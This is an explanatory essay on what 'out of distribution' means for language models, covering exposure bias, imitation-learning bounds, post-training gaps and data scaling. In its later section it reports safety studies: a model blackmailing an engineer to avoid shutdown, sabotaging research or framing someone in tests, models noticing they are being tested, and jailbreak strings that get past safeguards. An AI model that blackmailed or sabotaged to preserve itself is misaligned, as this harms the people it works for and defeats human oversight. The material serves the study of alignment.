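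One reply in the discussion was that nobody wants a model to reproduce a particular long text. Each next token only has to make sense after its prefix, and two people's writing would also drift apart in probability without either writing nonsense. The person who made the argument later retreated from the claim that language models are doomed, but still expected generalisation this far from the training data to be hard. So the argument shows that model text becomes easy to distinguish from real text, which is the second view's kind of difference, but it doesn't show that the model predicts badly on its own text.

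### Bounds from imitation learning

Researchers in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, have studied that question for longer. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert encountered. Pretraining does the same with text, where the source of the text is the expert and the next token is the action. The standard example is a self-driving car that learned from a careful driver. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, it is in a position the driver was never in, and it may not have learned how to steer back.

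Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out the worst case in 2010. Suppose that the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, and that after its first error it does everything wrong. An error at step t then spoils the remaining H − t steps, so the expected number of bad steps is up to about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon (H-t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

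With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, that is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic growth for a small language model that learns only from prefixes written by a larger one.

The classic remedy is the DAgger algorithm. The learner acts, the expert provides the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The benefit depends on *recoverability*, the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards. If that effect stays small, the bound grows with H instead of H².

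Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is often avoidable without asking the expert anything. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss of language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{average score lost} \le 8R \cdot \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{n},$$

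where R is the highest total score for a sequence, M is the number of different models that training could choose from, and n is the number of training sequences. The sequence length H doesn't appear. If R is 1, the logarithm is 1,000 and n is a million, the learner loses at most 0.8% of the score, whether its sequences have a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

The proof compares whole trajectories. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both are on the same path, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether we follow the learner or the expert. Training on the expert's data alone can therefore limit that chance, and the learner can lose at most R by disagreeing. Ross and Bagnell's bound starts from the average error per step, which can be the same whether the errors fall in a few sequences or are spread over many. LeCun's formula holds e fixed as H grows, but in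 Foster and colleagues' setting, e can fall as H rises because n longer sequences also contain more tokens to learn from.

The result holds only if the score for a whole sequence stays bounded, as it does when an answer is marked right or wrong. If each token is scored separately, the loss grows in proportion to H. The model must also reuse the same parameters at every position, as a Transformer does, because otherwise ln M grows with H too, and some available model must match the expert exactly. If the expert doesn't always continue a prefix in the same way, as human writers don't, the loss may shrink only as 1/√n, but it still doesn't depend on H when the total score is bounded.

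Foster and colleagues tested this by training networks to imitate other networks. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 500 did not make the imitation noticeably worse. But a small GPT-2 model trained to imitate another at closing brackets in the right order did worse on longer sequences. They attribute this to the task becoming more complex with length. The imitated network's weights grew as the sequences got longer, which supports their explanation, but only indirectly.

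The exact match is the most doubtful condition for language, since no network represents everything people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens without it. The paper measures a model's distance from the source by the squared *Hellinger distance* between their distributions over whole sequences, which is zero when the two are identical. Even if the best available model has a squared distance of only ε², next-token training can select one with a squared distance of about ε²H. If ε² is 0.0001 and H is 1,000, that can be about 0.1.

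They also prove that every training objective that sums a loss over tokens has this weakness in the worst case. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method takes too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the growth completely. Length can therefore hurt, but how much depends on how the model is wrong. Foster and colleagues' bound does not depend on H if some available model is close to the source under a stricter measure that heavily penalises giving real sequences far too little probability.

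### Measuring the harm from a model's own prefixes

To measure exposure bias in practice, we need to know what the right prediction would be after a prefix that the model wrote. For natural text, nobody knows. The problem disappears in *distillation*, where a small student model learns from a large teacher model, because the teacher's probabilities are available after any prefix. *DistillLens* (2026) describes a measure that uses this:

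1. Let the student write, and add up the KL divergence from the teacher to the student at every token.
2. Let the teacher write, and find the student's average divergence per token on the teacher's prefixes.
3. Multiply that average by the length, which gives the total expected without exposure bias.
4. Express the excess of the first total over the second as a percentage.

If a student diverges by 0.01 bits per token on the teacher's prefixes, the expected total over 200 tokens is 2 bits. A total of 3 bits on its own prefixes would be an excess of 50%. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a related comparison for models that handle both images and text, using 1,000 examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The accumulated error was larger on the student's own prefixes than on real ones, and the gap grew as the responses got longer.

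*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) includes a condition that could serve as the fourth view's definition of "out-of-distribution". The paper's bound on exposure bias applies only if the student, or a blend of student and teacher, is at most C times as likely as the teacher to produce any given prefix. If a prefix occurs in one in a million teacher texts but one in a thousand student texts, C must be at least 1,000. Under this definition, a very rare prefix can still be in distribution, as long as the student doesn't produce it much more often than the teacher does.

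### When real prefixes give away the answer

LeCun's argument supposes that the model predicts well as long as its prefix is correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which training on real prefixes prevents the model from learning even that. The model sees a *path-star* graph, in which several separate arms lead away from a central point, and has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. With two short arms, a problem might look like this:

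- Connections, in random order: 3→9, 7→5, 5→2, 7→3
- Start at 7 and finish at 2
- Correct answer: 7, 5, 2

The easy way to solve it is to work backwards from the goal, since only 5 leads to 2 and only 7 leads to 5. But during training, the model predicts the last number from a prefix that already contains "7, 5", so it can find the connection that begins with 5 and copy the number after it, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. The cheat works for every number except the first one after the start, where the model must choose an arm. Once the model has learned the cheat, that number is the only token left from which it could learn to search backwards.

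They trained Transformers and Mamba models on 200,000 such problems until the models fitted the training set perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms, no better than picking an arm at random. If a graph has five arms of four numbers each, a model that guesses the first number and copies the rest would get 80% of its tokens right when given correct prefixes, but would get only 20% of its paths right.

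Further tests supported the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the first number with one from a random arm, nearly all the models followed that arm to its end. When they trained models to write the path from goal to start, even small ones learned the task. They also hid the correct path during training by replacing it with meaningless tokens, so that the models had to predict all of it from the graph. Most of these models failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned to solve new problems.

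In the path-star result, which is often discussed alongside exposure bias, the model makes its mistake at the first free choice, before it has written anything wrong. The prefix at that point is a real problem from the training distribution. Calling the mistake out-of-distribution would hide its cause, which is that the training signal was too weak for the model to learn to look ahead. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) describes a training objective in which a model predicts tokens using context on both sides, and models trained this way solved the task reliably. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that models of the usual design can represent a solution, but leaves open whether they can learn one from real prefixes.

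### Models that continue their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen to 50% until turn 69.

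The drop in per-turn accuracy could have come from the conversation getting longer or from wrong totals building up in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically lower the score.

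Both causes mattered. With an error-free history, many models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*.

The effect can be explained without assuming that the prefix is unfamiliar. In Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning, a model infers from the text so far what kind of document it is reading. A list full of wrong totals is good evidence that whoever keeps it is bad at arithmetic, so the most likely continuation is another wrong total. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that self-conditioning and in-context learning both come from producing the most likely continuation. If so, a model that predicts text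 better would be more prone to the problem, because predicting the document well would make it fail at the task.

Reasoning removed the effect. Qwen3 models that think before they answer were as accurate at turn 100 with a history of only wrong answers as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation, and the models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may work out each turn afresh. Other remedies had mixed results:

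- Telling a model to check its previous total first helped some models early on, but it used up the context faster, and the checks themselves contained errors.
- Deleting older turns helped models that don't reason. It suits this task because only the latest total matters, and it would fail where a model needs information from much earlier.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested failed when they had to add more than about six numbers at once. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. These 2025 models all still wrote one token at a time, so the results show that LeCun's e is not a fixed property of autoregressive generation.

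Running totals are an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks with more realistic tasks. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on judgment, since an agent may also repeat an action because it fails to find a better one.

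### Training on the model's own output

DAgger's approach carries over to language models. In *on-policy* training, the model writes an answer and gets feedback on it from a teacher or an automatic score. The training prefixes therefore include the model's own phrasing, its mistakes and its attempts to correct them. A prefix such as "the total is 41, no, that's wrong" may be rare on the web, but it becomes familiar if the model often writes it and is rewarded for the correction that follows. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers proposed reinforcement learning to fix exposure bias as early as 2015.

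On-policy training needs feedback to select or correct the model's samples. If a model trains on random samples of its own text without such feedback, the average update is zero, because no other model fits those samples better than the one that produced them. This training also covers only the prefixes that the model reaches, and these change as the model changes, so the model has to keep generating new text.

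With on-policy training, we might also call a text in-distribution if it looks like the model's own writing. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. At each token, the test takes the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the expected surprise, and subtracts the actual surprise. The result averages zero on text that the model wrote itself. On text from another source, it averages below zero if the text is more surprising than expected, and above zero if the text is more predictable than expected, as 100 heads in a row would be for a model of the 90% coin.

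This is a version of the typicality rule that adjusts to every position. A software licence and a list of random passwords can both score near zero, because the model's expected surprise is low for the licence and high for the passwords. Most of the 1,700 transoms probably can too, since expected surprise is almost zero when the model gives nearly all its probability to the next "transom". When Zhang and colleagues compared models' own answers with answers from existing datasets, a few outlying tokens accounted for most of the difference. Most tokens in any fluent answer follow from grammar, and style shows in a few places, such as connecting words.

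They use the test to explain why fine-tuning on other people's answers often generalises worse than reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the largest changes where the model gives a token a very low probability, and these changes can damage what it learned before. Their method gives such tokens less weight and rewrites the training answers in the model's own style. It did better than DPO and SimPO, two methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

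Practising on imperfect prefixes doesn't always help. *S²LMR* (2026) describes a system that searches a long document in several steps, picking passages at each step based on its earlier picks. At the document length used in training, a version trained on its own picks scored within 0.04 of one trained only on correct picks. As documents got longer, the version trained on its own picks got worse noticeably faster than the other. The paper's explanation is that small mistakes in earlier picks rarely changed the next one, so there was little exposure bias to correct, and the wrong picks mainly added noise to the training.

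## Fifth view: the answer depends on the stage of training

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage has its own distribution. Pretraining uses a broad body of text. Post-training then uses far less data to shape the model's behaviour, mostly through example chats and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and gets higher rewards for better ones. Under the fifth view, an input can be ordinary for one stage but unlike anything in another, so "out of distribution" means little without naming the stage.

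Suppose a developer pretrains a model on the four sentences of the miniature language, then post-trains it on "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" so that it will write only about animals that sit. A user types "a dog". The pretraining text contains that prefix, followed by "ran", but no post-training sentence begins with "a". The model may have learned to end every sentence with "sat", or to do so only when the sentence begins with "the", since both rules fit the post-training data. If it learned the narrower rule, it will write "a dog ran", which is grammatical but is what the developer wanted to prevent.

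### Falling back on pretraining

Real post-training leaves many such gaps because it is much smaller than pretraining. *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the data used to align a model, meaning to make it behave as its developers intend, is often less than 0.1% of the pretraining corpus. If a model is pretrained on a billion documents and post-trained on a million examples, a situation that comes up in one text in a million would appear about 1,000 times in pretraining but only about once in post-training. There is a 37% chance that it would not appear in post-training at all, even if the examples were as varied as the web, and they are usually much less varied.

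Maxime Riché, in a list of what Riché calls speculations, distinguishes five out-of-distribution regimes by how a model might respond:

- *Absence of extractable information.* The model finds nothing relevant in the input and drifts towards its default behaviour.
- *Extreme information.* The model recognises the input's features, but they are stronger than any in training. It may go on behaving as it does at the edge of the familiar range.
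- *Inner out-of-distribution.* Each feature is familiar but the combination is new, and the model may blend its responses to the nearest familiar inputs. The fnurzle seems to belong here.
- *Far or disrupting out-of-distribution.* The input defeats the rules of thumb that the model uses for other unfamiliar inputs. Attackers can search for such inputs, and the garbled strings that get past safeguards are probably examples.
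- *Fine-tuning or jailbreaking out-of-distribution.* The input is outside the fine-tuning data but inside the pretraining data. The model stops applying what it learned in fine-tuning and falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

Only the fine-tuning regime requires more than one training distribution. It also predicts a distinctive failure, in which the model understands the input and responds competently but no longer behaves as it was trained to during post-training. A detector for confused or improbable text could easily miss this failure.

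Researchers who study safety training have a similar idea, *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't reach. *SG-Bench* (2024) credits Wei and colleagues with proposing it as one of the main reasons safety training fails. The paper adds that the training data can't cover every type of prompt people will use, and that safety training teaches models to write acceptable answers but doesn't account for tests that ask them to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

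### Defining the term by bad outputs

The writer who replied to eggsyntax argued that the term should cover only unusual inputs with unreasonable outputs. The example was a thought experiment in which the only way to prevent a great many deaths is to say something deeply offensive. GPT-3.5 answered that one should not say it, even in milder versions of the story. GPT-4 was more reluctant to decide but tended to give the same answer when pressed.

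The writer thought this behaviour very likely came from reinforcement learning on human preferences and not from pretraining. That is a plausible guess, but the reply doesn't report a test of the pretrained model. Philosophers have written about many dilemmas of this form, so pretraining text should contain plenty. Post-training probably contained many examples in which avoiding offensive language was right and few in which it led to deaths.

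If so, the model applied a habit from post-training where it made no sense, whereas in Riché's fine-tuning regime the model dropped such a habit. So if we know that a prompt is foreign to post-training, we can't predict from that alone whether the model will go wrong, or in which of these ways.

The obvious objection to this behavioural definition is that it is circular, as the third view threatened to be, and so can't predict bad outputs. It also rules out the sensible statement that a model behaves well out of distribution. And a prompt would stop being out-of-distribution once a better model handled it well, even though neither the prompt nor the training data had changed.

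The definition is still useful for sorting failures after they happen. The writer's point was partly that unusual inputs may go unnoticed, so a model that gives reasonable answers in normal use can have a serious hidden fault. But the objection holds for prediction, which requires choosing the unusual inputs first, then measuring how often the outputs are bad.

### Training on the test, on reasons and on stories

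Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this with a failure it called *agentic misalignment*. The tests place a model in a fictional scenario where it acts on its own through tools such as email and has a chance to pursue its goal unethically. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour mostly to a gap in post-training. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment data consisted of chats without tools. They think that the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as AI characters in its pretraining text might. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved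 fairly often when the AI was called Claude. When Anthropic ran a small version of its post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests that post-training was failing to remove the behaviour rather than causing it.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

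| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which the model also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

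The 15% is surprising because two thirds of the misbehaviour remained even though all of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed the model turning down a temptation much like those in the tests. To get the better examples, Kutasov and colleagues instructed the model to think about matters such as honesty and human oversight while it wrote its answers, then deleted the instruction before training on the answers. The model still acted correctly in these examples, and its answers now also explained why.

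Kutasov and colleagues called the advice data out-of-distribution because it differs from the tests in the kind of situation it presents. In the training chats, a user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the tests the model has the dilemma and must act. The advice data still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

Training on situations like the three tests did not reduce misalignment in a broader automated assessment, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included test-like situations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A developer who trains on situations like a test can therefore leave a problem unsolved and lose the ability to detect it.

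However, the advice data's success depended on the last step of preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so being unlike the tests is not what made the data work. The data also resembles the tests in an important way, since both involve reaching a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. They differ in format and in who has to act, but under the third view the tests might count as in distribution, because they call for the same principles.

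Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model falls back on. They trained base models (models fresh from pretraining) on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, then on ordinary chats. A large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. These figures come from a different starting model and a single test, so they can't be compared directly with the table. In a related experiment, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, far more data than the advice needed.

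### How far alignment training carries over

The benefits of the documents survived later reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, but that later training also aimed to make the model harmless. Training with a conflicting aim is a harder test. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses similar documents. Midtraining helped under favourable conditions, but small amounts of conflicting data later could override its effects, and these effects carried over inconsistently to behaviours that the training could not demonstrate. Most of these experiments used one fairly simple setting and a single training run per condition.

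Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, are also cautious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the most obvious training barely worked and the training that generalized was the best of many variants.

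Other studies have found training whose effects carry over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, behaved better in subjects outside the training scenarios and on separate alignment benchmarks. The results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because those models had less room to improve or needed better data.

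Bad behaviour can spread from narrow data too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o without safety training that misbehaved only in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, it misbehaved across a wide range of questions, about as much as a safety-trained version did after the same fine-tuning. So a narrow training stage can affect how a model responds to inputs unlike the data from that stage.

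How far the effects of one training stage generalize also depends on the stages around it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two models could end up with different values. In the miniature language, this would be like adding text before post-training that leads one model to learn "always write *sat*" and another to learn "write *sat* after *the*".

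Later stages can also undo earlier ones. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally remove safety learned in post-training, while safety learned in pretraining lasts better. In one comparison, a small model that had learned from a teacher with safety pretraining stayed safer through fine-tuning on school maths problems than a counterpart with ordinary safety post-training. Maths problems contain nothing harmful, so checking the new data for dangerous content would not have revealed the risk.

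### What a safety claim has to specify

The claim "This model is safe out of distribution" could refer to almost any of these results. A developer has to specify three things before anyone can check it.

On this view, whether an input is out-of-distribution depends on which stage of training it is compared with. A chatbot's pretraining text probably includes many stories about blackmail, while its post-training may include no case in which the chatbot itself could blackmail someone. The claim that such a case is out-of-distribution could therefore be true of post-training but false of pretraining.

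The developer also has to say which inputs are being compared and how those inputs differ. In the work of Kutasov and colleagues, the shift was from chats to autonomous action. Chen and colleagues use "out of distribution" for success on a new benchmark, but also for success on a larger model, which changes the model rather than the input. A method could pass one of these tests and fail another.

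Finally, the claim has to specify which behaviour was measured. A model that writes a persuasive blackmail email has understood its input very well, so a test of its abilities would show no problem. Results can also differ between measures of alignment. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model's recall of facts about the constitution without improving its alignment scores on open-ended questions.

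A claim with all three parts might be that, after post-training on chats about users' dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in about 1% of fictional tests of autonomous action, down from 22%. That claim doesn't cover other situations, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out cases in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Models also often suspect they are being tested, sometimes without saying so, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found with Claude Opus 4.6. A test may therefore differ from ordinary use in a way that changes the behaviour it measures.

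## How much unseen text a larger training set makes predictable

When a model does badly on unfamiliar inputs, its developer can train it on more text. How much this should help depends on what counts as in distribution. If an input counts only when the training set contains it, more text barely helps, because the passages that the training set shares with new text lengthen very slowly as the set grows. If an input counts when the model has learned the pattern it follows, one extra document can make many unseen sentences more predictable.

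Statisticians can estimate how much of a source a sample has missed, and researchers have measured how quickly language models' predictions improve as the training sample grows.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The missing mass is the chance that the source's next item is new to the training set. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it from the training set alone, even though it concerns items that nobody has collected. Good published the method in 1953.

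Suppose that a training set holds n items drawn independently from one source. Set one item aside and look for it among the others. It will be absent if it occurs only once in the whole set. So if s items occur exactly once, a share s/n of the items would have been new if they had arrived last. The order of independent draws doesn't matter, so the same share estimates the chance that the next draw will be new:

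$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{s}{n}.$$

The algebra confirms this. An item with probability p is absent from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^n.$$

The item occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all items and dividing by n gives the expected value of s/n:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}.$$

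The two sums differ only in the exponent, so the estimate is, on average, exactly right for a training set with one fewer item. That item makes a difference of at most 1/n.

The result for the miniature language's four sentences depends on what we count as an item. The last column shows the true missing mass if the source picks each word by flipping a coin.

| Item | Counts in the training set | Items seen once | Good–Turing estimate | True value for the coin-flipping source |
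|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | *the* 3, *a* 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two-word prefix | *the cat* 2, *the dog* 1, *a dog* 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Whole sentence | four sentences, once each | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three estimates are too high here, which is unsurprising with only four sentences. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, to about a thousandth for a sample of a million. But the estimates correctly show that the missing mass rises with the length of the item. If the items are whole web pages and the developer has removed duplicates, every page occurs once, so the estimate is 1 however many pages there are.

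The estimate also doesn't identify the missing items or measure whether a model could predict them. "The dog ran" and a sentence about quantum chemistry would both count simply as new.

### Why the missing mass can fall slowly

The missing mass shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on how the source distributes probability among items. If a source chooses among 1,000 equally likely items, the missing mass after n draws is about e^(−n/1000), which is below 1% after 5,000 draws and negligible after 10,000.

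Language is much less even. A few words are very common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as Zipf's law, and the same is true of names and subjects. Suppose that the item of rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r^a, with a somewhat above 1. After n draws, the sample will contain most items with a probability above 1/n and lack most of the others. The dividing line is at a rank of about n^(1/a). The total probability of everything beyond rank R is proportional to R^(1−a), so

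$$\text{missing mass} \propto n^{-(a-1)/a}.$$

This is a power law, and the exponent is small when a is close to 1:

| a | Exponent (a − 1)/a | Growth in the sample needed to halve the missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2,048 times |

Statisticians call such a source *heavy-tailed*. Each rare item has a tiny probability, but there are so many that together they make up a substantial share of the total. Doubling a large corpus will add many new rare names and subjects, but the next document will still quite often contain one that the corpus lacks.

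### A million games that all miss the same region

An item can be so rare that collecting more of the same data will never produce it. In a forum discussion of reinforcement learning, one commenter gave the example of a video game played by pressing buttons at random for 20 minutes. The source produces pairs of a playthrough and its score. Only one playthrough in a googol (10^100) scores above 7, because random presses almost never beat even the first mini-boss. Someone collects a million playthroughs to learn the source, and all score 7 or less. Is a playthrough that scores 30 out of distribution?

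The commenter saw an argument for each answer. The source can produce that playthrough, so it is in the support of the distribution the procedure was meant to learn. But every playthrough used for training came from the low-scoring part, so in practice the procedure learned only about that part. A player who beats the mini-boss also reaches a stage of the game that is not in the training set.

The formula for an absent item settles how likely such a gap is. If a region has probability p, a sample of n misses it entirely with probability

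$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

| Probability of the region | Chance that a million samples all miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in a million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in a googol | practically 100% |

A training set needs about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one from a region with probability p. If a million samples all miss a region, that is good evidence that its probability is below about 3 in a million. But it doesn't show whether the probability is 1 in 10 million, in which case a larger training set could include examples from the region, or 1 in a googol.

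The missing mass in this example is tiny if we count only two items, "high score" and "low score". The gap would also barely affect a model's average loss. Even if the model's surprisal on high-scoring playthroughs were 1,000 bits too high, its expected loss would rise by only 10^(−97) bits. Another participant in the discussion made the general point that guarantees about a fitted model's behavior on an input depend on having many similar training points, which force the model to predict that input well. Without any similar points, even the lowest possible loss is almost no evidence about what the model will do.

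This matters because people don't draw their requests at random from the training source. Someone might train a model on the million pairs and then ask it for a playthrough with a score of 30. A perfect copy of the source would produce one, because the source contains winning games and the request selects them. But the trained model has had to infer what winning games look like from other games.

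The remedy in this case is to collect data from a different source. One recording of a competent player contains more about the later stages of the game than any feasible number of recordings of random play. For web text, this means looking for documents on a neglected subject instead of collecting another trillion tokens in the same way.

### How far back a model can look

Missing mass underestimates how much unseen text a language model can predict, because it counts every new item as completely unfamiliar. Consider the prefix "The accountant who moved to Lisbon last spring sat down and opened the". Perhaps no training document contains this prefix, but the training set may contain thousands of otherwise different sentences in which "accountant" comes about a dozen words before "ledger" or "spreadsheet". A model can learn from these sentences that the distant word helps predict the next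 one, even if it has never seen the prefix.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to predict how fast loss falls as the training set grows. Researchers had long known that loss follows approximate power laws in the amount of data, but no earlier theory could predict the exponent for a modern language model trained on real text.

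The central quantity is the *prediction horizon*, the longest context that a model trained on D tokens can use to improve its next-token prediction. It depends on the strength of the relationship between tokens k positions apart. For every pair of tokens u and v, let

$$C_k(u,v) = \Pr(u, \text{ then } v \text{ after } k \text{ positions}) - \Pr(u)\Pr(v).$$

The correlation between two tokens at distance k is how much more or less often they occur that far apart than they would by chance. The values for all pairs of tokens in a fixed vocabulary form a large table, whose largest *singular value* measures its strongest pattern. Cagnetta and colleagues found that this strength falls with distance approximately as a power law, k^(−β).

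A finite training set also contains accidental patterns. If two unrelated words happen to occur a dozen positions apart slightly too often, the table for that distance will show a correlation that isn't real. This noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√D. A real pattern at distance k becomes detectable when its strength exceeds the noise, so the horizon is where the two are equal:

$$k^{-\beta} = D^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k^*(D) \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

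For example, if we ignore constant factors, a pattern of strength 0.001 becomes distinguishable from noise at about a million tokens, and one of strength 0.0001 at about 100 million.

The other statistic is how much a longer context helps. Let h_k be the average uncertainty about the next token, in bits, for a reader who knows the k tokens before it and predicts perfectly. As k grows, h_k falls towards the entropy rate h, and the part still to be gained also follows a power law:

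$$h_k - h \propto k^{-\gamma}.$$

A model with a horizon of k* can't do better than h_(k*). Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it soon comes close to this limit, because it learns to use the tokens within its horizon faster than the horizon grows. Substituting the horizon into the last formula then gives the scaling law:

$$L(D) - h \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

The left side is the *excess loss*, the part of the loss above the entropy rate. The exponent depends only on two properties of the text, not on the model.

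### Testing the law on stories and encyclopedia articles

Cagnetta and colleagues obtained β by counting pairs of tokens in TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, and WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. For γ, they trained models on increasing amounts of text and measured the loss after each number of preceding tokens. They could not use counting here because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. The loss can't fall below h_k, and for short contexts it settled towards a stable curve, which they took as their estimate of h_k.

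γ comes from trained models, so the prediction is not completely independent of the kind of system it is about. But several types of network, including Transformers and Mamba, gave consistent values, and their curves agreed with those of infini-gram, which looks up matching text instead of learning. This is good evidence that γ mainly describes the text.

The last two rows below follow from the exponents.

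| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| γ, benefit of longer context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, weakening of correlations with distance | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth of the horizon with 10 times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall in excess loss with 10 times the data | 35% | 28% |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models from scratch on different amounts of text. They made the models large enough, and trained them long enough, that the amount of data was the main constraint. Loss fell at close to the predicted rate on both TinyStories and WikiText. On TinyStories, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction, within the error ranges, when they fitted it to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on the curve. On WikiText, it agreed when they fitted it to all 8 points.

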